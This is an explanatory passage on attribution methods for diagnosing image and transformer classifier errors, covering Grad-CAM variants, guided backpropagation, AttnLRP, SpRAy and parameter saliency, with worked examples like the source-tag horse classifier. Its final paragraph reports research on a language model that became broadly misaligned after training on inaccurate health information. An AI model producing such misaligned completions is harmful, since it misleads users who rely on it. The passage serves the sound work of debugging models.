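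2. Average the gradient over the cells of each feature map k to get one weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij, where A^k is the feature map and Z is its number of cells.
3. Add up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

In a simplified husky picture with two cells, the ears are on the left and the snow is on the right. The ear filter responds with (1, 0) and the snow filter with (0, 2). For the contrast, their weights are −1 and 1, so the weighted sum is −1 on the left and 2 on the right. After the final ReLU, the map is (0, 2). It highlights the snow, but the ears appear to have had no effect, although they opposed the error.

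Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what favoured the chosen class, and their maps located objects less accurately without it. Someone investigating a mistake can see what counted against that class by reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) describes this second map as showing what the network would have relied on without the evidence for its prediction.

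The averaging in the second step also loses information. If a filter's response raises a class's score in one corner of the image and lowers it in another, the two gradients can cancel. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each gradient by the response in the same cell.

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues changed the target of Grad-CAM to explain why a network predicted class P rather than class Q. They computed the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label, backpropagated it to the last convolutional layer, and used the averaged gradients as filter weights. Filters with positive weights increase this loss and so steer the network away from Q. For a correctly classified spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body, while the contrast with a flamingo highlighted the spoonbill's neck, which lacks the flamingo's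 S shape.

When the network is wrong and Q is the true class, this loss is the ordinary training loss, so the map combines the contrasts between Q and every wrong class.

The method is most useful for classes that look alike. For a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, the map contrasting "bull mastiff" with "boxer", another breed of dog, highlighted the snout. But most of the 999 possible contrasts gave nearly the same map, because the dog's face distinguishes a bull mastiff equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. When Prabhushankar and colleagues set Q to the predicted class itself, the map highlighted the cat, which was reducing the network's confidence in "bull mastiff".

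### Sharp pictures that depend little on the class

Two other methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, produce much crisper pictures than the plain gradient by changing how the signal passes backward through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. DeconvNet ignores the ReLU's input and blocks the signal if it is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both rules.

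Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to 0, which removes the evidence against an error. In the husky network, the contrast's signal is −1 at the ear unit and 1 at the snow unit, so guided backpropagation changes the ear unit's signal to 0 and leaves the snow unit's at 1.

A more serious problem is that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce the input image, whichever class one traces. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by a positive signal. A filter responds only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so when many such filters are added up, their differences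 cancel and the patch remains. Choosing another class changes the individual signals, but without the negative ones their average is the same positive number. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

In trained networks, the filters respond to learned patterns such as edges, so patches without these patterns drop out and the picture looks cleaner than a copy of the image. Which patches remain still depends very little on the class. DeconvNet behaves similarly in networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window.

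Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs with the image classifier VGG-16. They made maps for two randomly chosen logits per photograph, and on average the two maps differed much more with the plain gradient than with the other methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map greatly but left the other two maps almost the same. A developer who used guided backpropagation to compare the correct and incorrect predictions would therefore find hardly any trace of the error.

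This also affects Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation picture to combine class information with fine detail. Only the Grad-CAM map depends much on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Guided Grad-CAM showed the stripes of a "tiger cat", but the stripes would probably look just as sharp if the network had given the same region another label.

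### What AttnLRP changes for attention layers

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens, such as word fragments or image patches. In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key gives a raw score, softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights A, and the output O is the sum of the values V multiplied by these weights:

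A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

where d is the length of a key. Basic LRP assumes that the weights between units are fixed. In an attention layer, the network computes both A and V from the input. Gradient times input has trouble with such products as well. For a single product a·v, it gives a·v to each factor, so the scores add up to twice the output.

An earlier method, CP-LRP, avoids the difficulty by treating the attention weights as constants and passing all relevance through the values. This ignores why the network attended to one token and not another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. It splits the products of queries and keys in the same way.

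The softmax inside the layer needs a rule of its own:

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is a raw score, s_i is its softmax output, and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. Suppose two tokens have raw scores 1 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and 1 unit of relevance arrives at the first weight. The first raw score then gets 1 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.269 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.731 is not assigned to any input. Achtibat and colleagues accepted this gap because softmax produces positive weights even when all raw scores are zero, much as a bias produces an output without any input. They found that most earlier variants that forced the total to match could become numerically unstable.

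AttnLRP needs little more computation than one backward pass, and in its developers' tests on language models and image transformers, it identified influential inputs better than the alternatives. Papers from 2026 still use it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* rewrites it as the input times a modified gradient, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses its rules to score tokens in models that handle both text and images.

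Halving each product makes the scores depend on the order of the calculation, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as independent of such details under its standard rules, but this is not true of the halving rule.

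You et al. also compared the scores with the change in output after removing one token at a time. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify reviews, CP-LRP's scores agreed with these changes better than AttnLRP's. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in existing LRP methods for transformers, which send no relevance to the signals that encode each token's position.

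### Drawing the map

All these methods can give both positive and negative scores, except Grad-CAM with its ReLU and saliency maps that use absolute values. A heatmap can show the sign by colour, for example red for features that counted towards the wrong answer and blue for those that counted against it. Signed scores are the better default for investigating a mistake, because absolute values would make the husky's ears look like a lesser cause of the error when they actually counted against it.

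For colour pictures, we must also choose how to combine each pixel's red, green and blue scores into one. If the scores are 3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, while the largest absolute value is 3. The sum preserves the pixel's share of the target, but the largest absolute value makes the pixel bright even though its three contributions cancel.

Programs usually rescale the scores so that the largest one gets the strongest colour. A mistake with a contrast of 0.001 can then look as strong as one with a contrast of 10. Rescaling can also distort comparisons between maps. Gradient times input gives (1, 2) for the wolf logit and (2, 0) for the husky logit, and subtracting the second from the first gives the correct contrast scores of (−1, 2). If the developer first scales each map to sum to 1, the difference is (−0.67, 0.67), which wrongly makes the ears and the snow look equally strong.

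Coarse maps also have to be enlarged to the size of the picture. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The program fills in the pixels between cell centres by interpolation. This makes the outline of a highlighted region smooth, so the outline does not show where the network detected an edge.

### What researchers should report with a map

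Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should publish with an attribution. The table applies the checklist to the integrated gradients of the husky's contrast.

| Item to report | Husky example |
|---|---|
| Network and target | Two-feature ReLU network; wolf logit minus husky logit |
| Features and display | Ear shape and snow; signed scores without rescaling |
| Baseline | No ears and no snow |
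| Meaning of an absent feature | A value of zero |
| Path or sampling method | Straight line from the baseline to the photograph |
| Mathematical properties | Scores sum to the change in the contrast |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the gradient is constant along the path |
| Check that the map depends on the trained network | Not carried out |
| Test of accuracy or stability | Removing the snow lowers the contrast by 2, as its score predicts |
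| Known weaknesses | Another baseline gives other scores; a husky without ears is unrealistic |

The list also helps when two maps of the same mistake disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both maps trace the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature, and then measuring the approximation error. In the husky example, one map can give the ears −1 and another 0 only because the second used a snowless husky as its baseline.

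## What maps of misclassified images show

A network can misclassify an image because of misleading evidence or missing evidence. Misleading evidence is a feature that favours the wrong answer, such as the snow behind the husky. Missing evidence is a feature that the correct answer depends on but is absent or too weak, such as ears hidden under a hood. Heatmaps show misleading evidence better, since they can only colour what is in the picture. With the ears hidden, the ear feature is 0, so gradient times input gives it a score of 0 and assigns the whole contrast to the snow.

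Even when both features are visible, a single map may not show which one is unusual. The husky's contrast of 1 is its snow value of 2 minus its ear value of 1. Removing the snow would correct the answer, and so would raising the ear value to 3. If most huskies in the training data have an ear value of 1 and hardly any snow, the snow is unusual. If most have an ear value of 3 and a snow value of 2, the ears are unusually faint. The map gives the ears −1 and the snow 2 in both cases, so a developer has to compare the photograph with other pictures of huskies.

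### Early diagnoses from pairs of maps

Sundararajan and colleagues compared maps for the predicted and the correct label on two photographs misclassified by Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The first photograph contained two objects, and each label's map highlighted the matching object. The researchers suspected that the network had recognised both objects and only ranked the labels in the wrong order. In the second photograph, the network had labelled a cricket "mantis". The two maps were largely similar, and the map for "mantis" highlighted the cricket. The researchers considered this error more serious because the fault seemed to lie in how the network recognised a mantis.

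They did not test either diagnosis. For the photograph with two objects, one could cover the object that matches the predicted label and run the network again. If the fault was only in the ranking, the correct label should move to the top. Whether the network made a mistake there is also debatable, since ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several things. Covering part of the picture would help less with the cricket, because the same pixels supported both labels.

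Selvaraju and colleagues made similar pairs of maps for ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 got wrong. In two of their four examples, the correct class was not among the network's top five guesses. They attributed some of the errors to ambiguous ImageNet labels and found that other predictions, which at first looked unreasonable, made sense once the map showed which region had supported them. They did not count the errors in each group. Their interpretation also needs some caution, because a map for a wrong label nearly always highlights something, and a person who knows the label can often see a resemblance to it in the highlighted region.

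The correct label's map can look right even when the network gives that label almost no probability. In another example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat almost imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They presented this robustness as a strength of Grad-CAM, but it also means that the correct label's map may reveal little about an error.

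### Comparing an image with others of its class

Hartley and colleagues addressed the need for a comparison by recording how strongly each filter usually counts for each class. They used the last convolutional layer and scored filter n by

α_n = average over all cells of (filter response × gradient of the class score)

They computed this score for all the training images, which gave a distribution for each pair of class and filter, or 512,000 in total for VGG16's 512 filters and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For a new image, they compared each filter's score with its distribution for the true class. A score above the 99.9th percentile was a "surprise", meaning the filter was unusually active. A score below the 0.1th percentile was an "expectation", meaning the network would normally have found more of the filter's feature in an image of this class.

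About one training image in a thousand exceeds the upper threshold for any given filter, so with 512 filters, an ordinary training image has about 0.5 surprising filters on average. Finding a surprising filter in a misclassified image is therefore only weak evidence that the filter caused the error.

To summarise a whole image, Hartley and colleagues averaged the deviations of all N filters from their usual scores μ_cn for the true class c:

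β = (1/N) Σ_n (α_n − μ_cn)

A negative β means that the filters together counted less for the true class than they usually do. This was much more common among errors in the ImageNet validation set:

| Images with negative β | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 86.60% | 90.20% |
| Correctly classified | 45.88% | 47.67% |

Researchers concluded that most errors happen because an image lacks features the network expects, and that fewer happen because unexpected features overpower the rest.

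Since β ranks the images of a class almost exactly as the correct class's logit does, the table shows only that most misclassified images have a below-average logit for the correct class. This is partly expected, because an image is misclassified when another class has a higher logit, and that is more likely when the correct class's logit is low.

The calculation of β does not use the wrong class's logit. In the husky network, the husky logit depends only on the ears. Suppose a photograph has an ear value of 0.9, just below the average of 1, and an extreme snow value of 5. Its husky logit is slightly below average, so β would count the error as missing evidence, even though the unusual feature of the picture is the snow. The correct class's logit can also be low because features present in the image count against that class. Separating the two kinds of error would also require comparing the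 wrong class's logit with its usual value.

The measure helps predict which images are at risk of misclassification. VGG16 misclassified about 14,200 of the 50,000 validation images. Given the percentages in the table, it was wrong on about 43% of the images with a negative β and 9% of the rest.

Errors at the two extremes of β also looked different from each other. When β was high, the network had usually chosen a class that looks much like the true one. It labelled a ram "bighorn", a moving van "trailer truck" and a roll of paper towel "toilet tissue". In several of these pairs, both labels could apply to the same picture, as with the ambiguous labels that Selvaraju and colleagues found. When β was low, the object was often very small or the picture differed from the rest of its class, for example in its medium.

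### The goldfish that came out as a roundworm

VGG16 mislabelled a picture of goldfish as "roundworm". Hartley and colleagues tried several standard methods on the picture, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, and the maps highlighted the fish. A developer who saw only these maps would conclude that the network had used the right part of the picture, but would not learn why it chose the wrong label.

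They then looked for a surprising filter and sent the gradient back through that filter alone by setting the gradients of all other filters in the layer to zero. The resulting map highlighted the fish at the bottom of the picture. To find out what the filter responds to, they collected the training images that activated it most, and these showed wheels. When they covered the bottom fish, the network classified the picture correctly.

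The ordinary maps failed here because they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages. The maps highlighted the eyes in three faces, but the network estimated one person's age at 3 to 7, another's at 25 to 32 and the third's at over 60. The paper's method sends relevance back through one chosen filter at a time and shows example images for which that filter mattered most. These examples pointed to large irises for the youngest face and wrinkles around the eyes for the oldest.

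The wheel filter only partly explains the goldfish error. The example doesn't show why wheels should suggest a roundworm, and Hartley and colleagues wrote only that this was "presumably" the cause. For a picture of velvet that the network labelled "swimming trunks", the surprising filter responded to jigsaw puzzles, and they also could not say why that would favour swimming trunks.

The close match between β and the true class's logit suggests that the filter scores trace the true class, which would be a deeper problem. If so, a surprising filter is one that added unusually much to the goldfish logit. It can cause an error only by adding even more to another class's logit, which the score does not measure. The husky network with its additional coyote logit of 4·h1 − 1.5 shows that this can happen. A husky with an ear value of 1 and no snow gets 2 for husky and 2.5 for coyote. Reducing the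 ear value to 0.5 changes these to 1 and 0.5, so weakening a feature that supports "husky" corrects the answer. But filters that favour the wrong class without adding to the true class's logit would not count as surprising. Scoring each filter by its effect on the contrast would find them.

Hartley and colleagues tried the same kind of repair on all the images that VGG16 misclassified. They divided each image into between 100 and 400 small regions, ranked these by their importance to the most surprising filter, and replaced the top ones with the average colour, varying the number replaced from 1 to 100. This corrected 5,116 images, or about 36% of the errors, under at least one setting. Ranking the regions by the ordinary gradient instead corrected 4,554, or about 32%.

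These totals make both methods look better than they are, because an image counted as fixed if any of 44 combinations of settings produced the true label, which the researchers already knew. The best single setting used the surprising filter and removed 30 of 400 regions. It corrected 1,459 images, about 10% of the errors, compared with 1,180 for the ordinary gradient's best setting. When the researchers removed only one region, the ordinary gradient corrected more images than the filter at every region size, for example 913 against 781 with 100 regions. The filter did better only when they removed several regions, which fits poorly with the claim that it locates the harmful part more precisely. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how many errors disappear after almost any disturbance.

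### Features that the network expected but did not find

When a network misclassifies an image because evidence is missing, the image has no region to highlight. Hartley and colleagues instead took the filter that fell furthest below its usual score and displayed the training images of the true class that activated it most. The reader must then work out what those images have in common and whether the misclassified image lacks it.

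Some of the missing features belonged to the object. In a misclassified picture of a violin, the instrument and bow were both present but small, and the inactive filter normally responded to the bow. In a picture of a peacock, the inactive filter normally responded to the tail and crest, which were also too small.

Some of the missing features belonged to the background. VGG16 failed to recognise a gila monster, a kind of lizard, on reddish ground. The filter that should have been active responded to the pale surfaces around gila monsters in the training images, not to the animals. When Hartley and colleagues recoloured the ground white in a photo editor, the network gave the correct label. The network also missed a partridge among bare branches, and the inactive filter in that case responded to leaves in other partridge pictures.

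The lizard example is a single hand-edited image, so it's not known how often such a repair works. It does show that the missing evidence may be a spurious feature. The network relied on a pale background for some of its correct answers, and this caused an error only when the ground was a different colour. Adding the missing feature to the image corrects the prediction, but the network still relies on the background.

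### A horse classifier that depended on a source tag

Researchers found the best-known fault of this kind by studying correct predictions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the others, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

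Lapuschkin and colleagues then traced the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had adapted to both classifiers. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for some pictures instead highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade while researchers used the collection as a benchmark.

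They checked the tag's role by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. They compared such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

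The same spurious feature can therefore cause both kinds of error, since the classifier lacks evidence it relies on when a horse has no tag and is misled when a car has one. Neither error was likely in the test set, where tags appeared on horse pictures about as often as in the training set, so the tag raised the test score. A developer who mapped only the misclassified images would have been unlikely to find the fault, because the tag was helping the classifier get other pictures right, and a map of a missed horse without a tag has nothing in the corner to highlight.

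Errors do sometimes reveal a spurious feature. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on the test set, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, the retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set. The maps helped suggest the cause because the test included people who did not fit the pattern in the training data.

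### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Finding the source tag by eye meant looking through many heatmaps of correct predictions. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups that look alike. A person then needs to inspect only a few groups. The method works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class and shrink all the maps to the same small size.
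2. Link each map to its most similar neighbours, which gives a table W with w_ij = 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute L = D − W, where D is a table with the number of links of each map on its diagonal.
4. Find the eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that describe how the maps hang together, and count those close to zero before the first large jump. This gives the number of groups.
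5. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign each map to a group.

For example, two heatmaps might highlight a horse and two others a tag. If each map is linked only to the other map of the same object, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between one horse map and one tag map changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Two are still at or near zero, so the method still finds two groups.

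SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. Maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events. Maps in the other two highlighted the source tag, one group in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a plain strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

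After SpRAy groups the heatmaps, a person still has to decide that a tag is irrelevant to whether an image shows a horse and that a rider might be an acceptable clue. SpRAy can also find a spurious feature only if the feature produces a distinct pattern in enough heatmaps.

### How well the search for spurious features works in 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions and compared five ways of correcting the networks. Their five datasets each had two classes and one known spurious feature:

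| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour tint of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, which they used as it was. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images. For example, most smiling people had a bold watermark and most others a faint one. The exceptions formed a minority group in each class, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. Each minority group made up 1% of the images, with 8 for training and 2 for validation. The asymmetric version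 had only one minority group.

The resulting faults barely showed in ordinary accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations of class and tint, and to 9.2% in the worst group. In CelebA Smiling, a heatmap of a person who was not smiling showed how such an error can arise. The mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", but a bold watermark counted against that label and may have caused the error.

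SpRAy's task was to identify from the heatmaps which images contained the spurious feature. It succeeded almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images it grouped as people who weren't smiling but had a bold watermark belonged in that group. It produced no usable groups for CelebA Blond, where the maps often clustered by background colour. It also produced none for one of the two classes in symmetric Camelyon17, where a black bar across a few images dominated the result.

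Even the successful results took a lot of manual work. Clustering programs almost never found usable groups, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They also tried many settings and already knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubted that someone without this knowledge could obtain the same groups. In their experience, it mattered more that the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups than that they looked clear. Clear-looking maps did not reliably lead to good groups, and on Squares some poor-looking maps worked very well.

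The source tag in the horse pictures was easier to detect than the watermark. The tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the pictures, whereas the watermark was in every picture at varying strength and its exceptions were very rare. The 2026 results therefore don't contradict the original finding, but they show that a SpRAy analysis that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a network is sound.

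Delzer and Bender then applied the correction methods. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four groups and then over all nine versions of the datasets. For every method that needs to know which images contain the spurious feature, these figures use the true answers:

| Method | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equally large groups | 68.8% |
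| Group DRO | Gives groups with a high loss more weight in training | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the spurious feature's direction from a hidden layer | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that expose the network's errors | 84.1% |

Results were usually worse with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Most of the datasets had only two validation images in each minority group, so the choice of the best settings also depended partly on chance.

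Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) came first on six of the nine versions. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method uses neither heatmaps nor SpRAy's groups, so we can learn little from its success about how useful heatmaps are for correcting a network. It also had a strong teacher, a second network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse training images that the network had mostly learned already, which probably hurt its results. Delzer and Bender had both worked on earlier papers about CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

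CFKD also had one clear failure, on asymmetric Camelyon17, where it left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% while deep feature reweighting reached 81.8%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong, because they lacked the medical expertise to judge whether a change in the cells had turned healthy tissue into a tumour.

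## Tracing an error to filters and training examples

A heatmap shows where in a picture the misleading evidence lay, but not which part of the network mishandled it. If the heatmap highlights the snow in the misclassified husky picture, it could look the same whether the snow unit responds to any white surface or detects snow correctly but has too large a weight into the wolf logit. The heatmap also doesn't show which training examples led the network to link snow with wolves. They could be wolves photographed in winter or a few mislabeled huskies, and the two problems need different fixes.

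The weight derivatives used in training show which weights the loss is most sensitive to. A developer can also compare them with the derivatives for a training image to see whether learning from that image would reduce or increase the error.

### Ranking filters by their gradients

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used the weight derivatives to rank the filters of image classifiers, and called the scores parameter saliency. For a misclassified image and its correct label, the method works as follows:

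1. Compute the loss and take the absolute value of its derivative for every weight θ_i: s_i = |∂L/∂θ_i|.
2. Average these values over the n_k weights of each filter k: s̄_k = (1/n_k) Σ_i s_i.
3. Compare the result with the filter's mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k over a validation set: ŝ_k = (s̄_k − μ_k) / σ_k.
4. Select the filters with the highest ŝ_k and compute a second gradient, back to the pixels that drive their scores.

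In the husky network, the derivative for the weight from the snow input to the snow unit is 0.731 × 2 = 1.462, and the derivative for the corresponding ear weight is −0.731 × 1 = −0.731. If we treat each unit as a filter with one weight, its average is the absolute value of that derivative, which is 1.462 for snow and 0.731 for ears. Suppose that over many pictures this average has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the snow unit, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the ear unit. The standardised scores are then 2.9 for snow and 0.8 for ears, so the snow unit stands out more clearly than it did before standardising.

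Without standardisation, the same early-layer filters would tend to top the list for every image, because their gradients are usually larger than those of filters in deep layers. Early filters detect edges and textures that occur in almost every picture, there are fewer of them, and their effects build up through later layers. The validation images must be ones the network did not train on, since training drives the gradients on the training images close to zero.

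For the last step, Levin and colleagues copied the list of scores ŝ, multiplied the entries of the ten highest-scoring filters by 100 to get a second list ŝ′, and measured the cosine distance D between the two. The pixel map is

M = |∇_x D(ŝ, ŝ′)|

Since ŝ consists of gradients, this is a derivative of derivatives. Bright pixels show where a small change would most affect how far the chosen filters stand out from the rest.

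Misclassified images had higher scores on average than correctly classified ones, which Levin and colleagues took as a sign that salient filters are malfunctioning. The method partly guarantees this result, because the loss gradient is small for confident correct predictions, whatever the filters are doing.

### Switching filters off and tuning them

To test the ranking, Levin and colleagues switched off the most salient filters for each ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified, setting the filters' weights and biases to zero. With up to 100 filters off, the network's confidence in the wrong class fell by as much as 30%. Switching off 100 random filters lowered it by only about 7%, and switching off the least salient filters had no effect.

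Turning off about 20 filters raised confidence in the correct class the most. Turning off about 30 corrected 12% of the network's errors. Turning off more than that corrected fewer errors, presumably because it also removed filters the network needed.

The 30% drop is limited evidence that the most salient filters are specific to errors. Switching them off also lowered the network's confidence on correctly classified images, so these filters seem to matter to whatever the network predicts. Adding a little random noise to them had much the same effect on errors as switching them off, which also suggests that the network is generally sensitive to changes in these filters. The corrected predictions are better evidence, but even at the best number of filters, 88% of the errors remained.

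Levin and colleagues next left the filters on and took a single training step on one misclassified image at a time, changing only a chosen set of filters. Changing the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as changing the whole network did. They treated this as a sanity check, and it is little more than that, because a gradient step lowers the loss fastest where the gradients are large.

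The researchers also measured the effect of tuning on other images. For each image used for tuning, they found the ten misclassified images in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set, with the most similar lists of filter scores. Tuning the salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than tuning random or least salient filters, although the network had not been trained on the neighbours' labels.

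Neighbours often shared a recognisable mistake. The neighbours of a basset hound that the network took for a beagle showed dogs from above or with their legs out of the picture, which hid the main difference between the breeds. Most neighbours involved the same two classes, sometimes with the true and predicted classes swapped. Taking absolute values in the first step of the method helps explain these swaps, because swapping the classes roughly flips the sign of each weight's derivative, and the absolute value discards that sign.

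The search for neighbours covered only misclassified images, so this test could measure corrections but not new errors. Levin and colleagues acknowledged that their targeted tuning introduced new errors.

### A great white shark taken for a killer whale

ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale. The picture also contained a seal and a boat, and the pixel map for the ten most salient filters highlighted both. The network may have mistaken the seal for a killer whale.

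Levin and colleagues covered the seal and ran the network again. The probability of "killer whale" fell and that of "great white shark" rose, but the label stayed wrong. When they instead covered the areas the map highlighted most strongly, the network gave the correct label. Covering the fainter highlighted areas as well raised its confidence in the shark further. Covering parts the map did not highlight, such as a person or a stretch of water, made the network more confident in "killer whale" than it had been at the start.

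They then cut out the region with the seal and the boat and pasted it into 40 other pictures of great white sharks, all of which the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. Many killer whale pictures in ImageNet show man-made structures that look like the boat, so Levin and colleagues suggested that the network had learned to associate the combination of a sea creature and such a structure with killer whales. A Grad-CAM map for "killer whale" emphasized the boat and the sky much less.

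The pasting test is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the region influences predictions on pictures other than the one in which the researchers found it. The average increase in probability is too small to change a confident prediction, though, and an unrelated patch of the same size might also have raised the probability somewhat. Covering only the boat would help to show whether the network responds to the combination or just to boats. Levin and colleagues also reported that the ten filters' scores fell by up to 80% as they covered more of the highlighted region, but some fall was inevitable once the network became more confident in the correct label.

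Levin and colleagues found a similar result in a larger experiment, in which they trained another ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and collected its errors on the other half. Covering highlighted pixels outside the labelled object raised the average probability of the correct class and lowered that of the wrong one. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the object had no significant effect on either probability.

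### Where a change would help and where the fault lies

A large gradient marks a weight whose adjustment would reduce the loss, but that weight may not be the cause of the error. In the husky network, the weight from the snow unit to the husky logit is 0, so it contributes nothing to the wrong answer. Yet the loss's derivative with respect to it has an absolute value of 1.462, as large as that for the weight from snow to wolf. Raising the snow-to-husky weight above 0.5 would correct the prediction for this photograph, but only by making the network treat snow as a sign of a husky.

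Multiplying each derivative by the weight's value removes this confusion. The unused weight's score becomes 0, while the score of the weight from snow to wolf stays at 1.462. *FairFLRep* (2025), a method for repairing networks that make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, similarly combines a weight's loss gradient with its forward impact on the output.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, made the same distinction for the internal features of a language model. A feature's gradient shows how strongly it could affect a given answer. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the feature's activity and its average gives an estimate of how strongly it did affect the answer. They ranked features by this product in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health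 information, then strengthened or suppressed the top 100. More of these features changed the misaligned behaviour than did features in a set of 100 chosen only because their activity differed from that in an aligned model. The comparison did not include a ranking by gradient alone.

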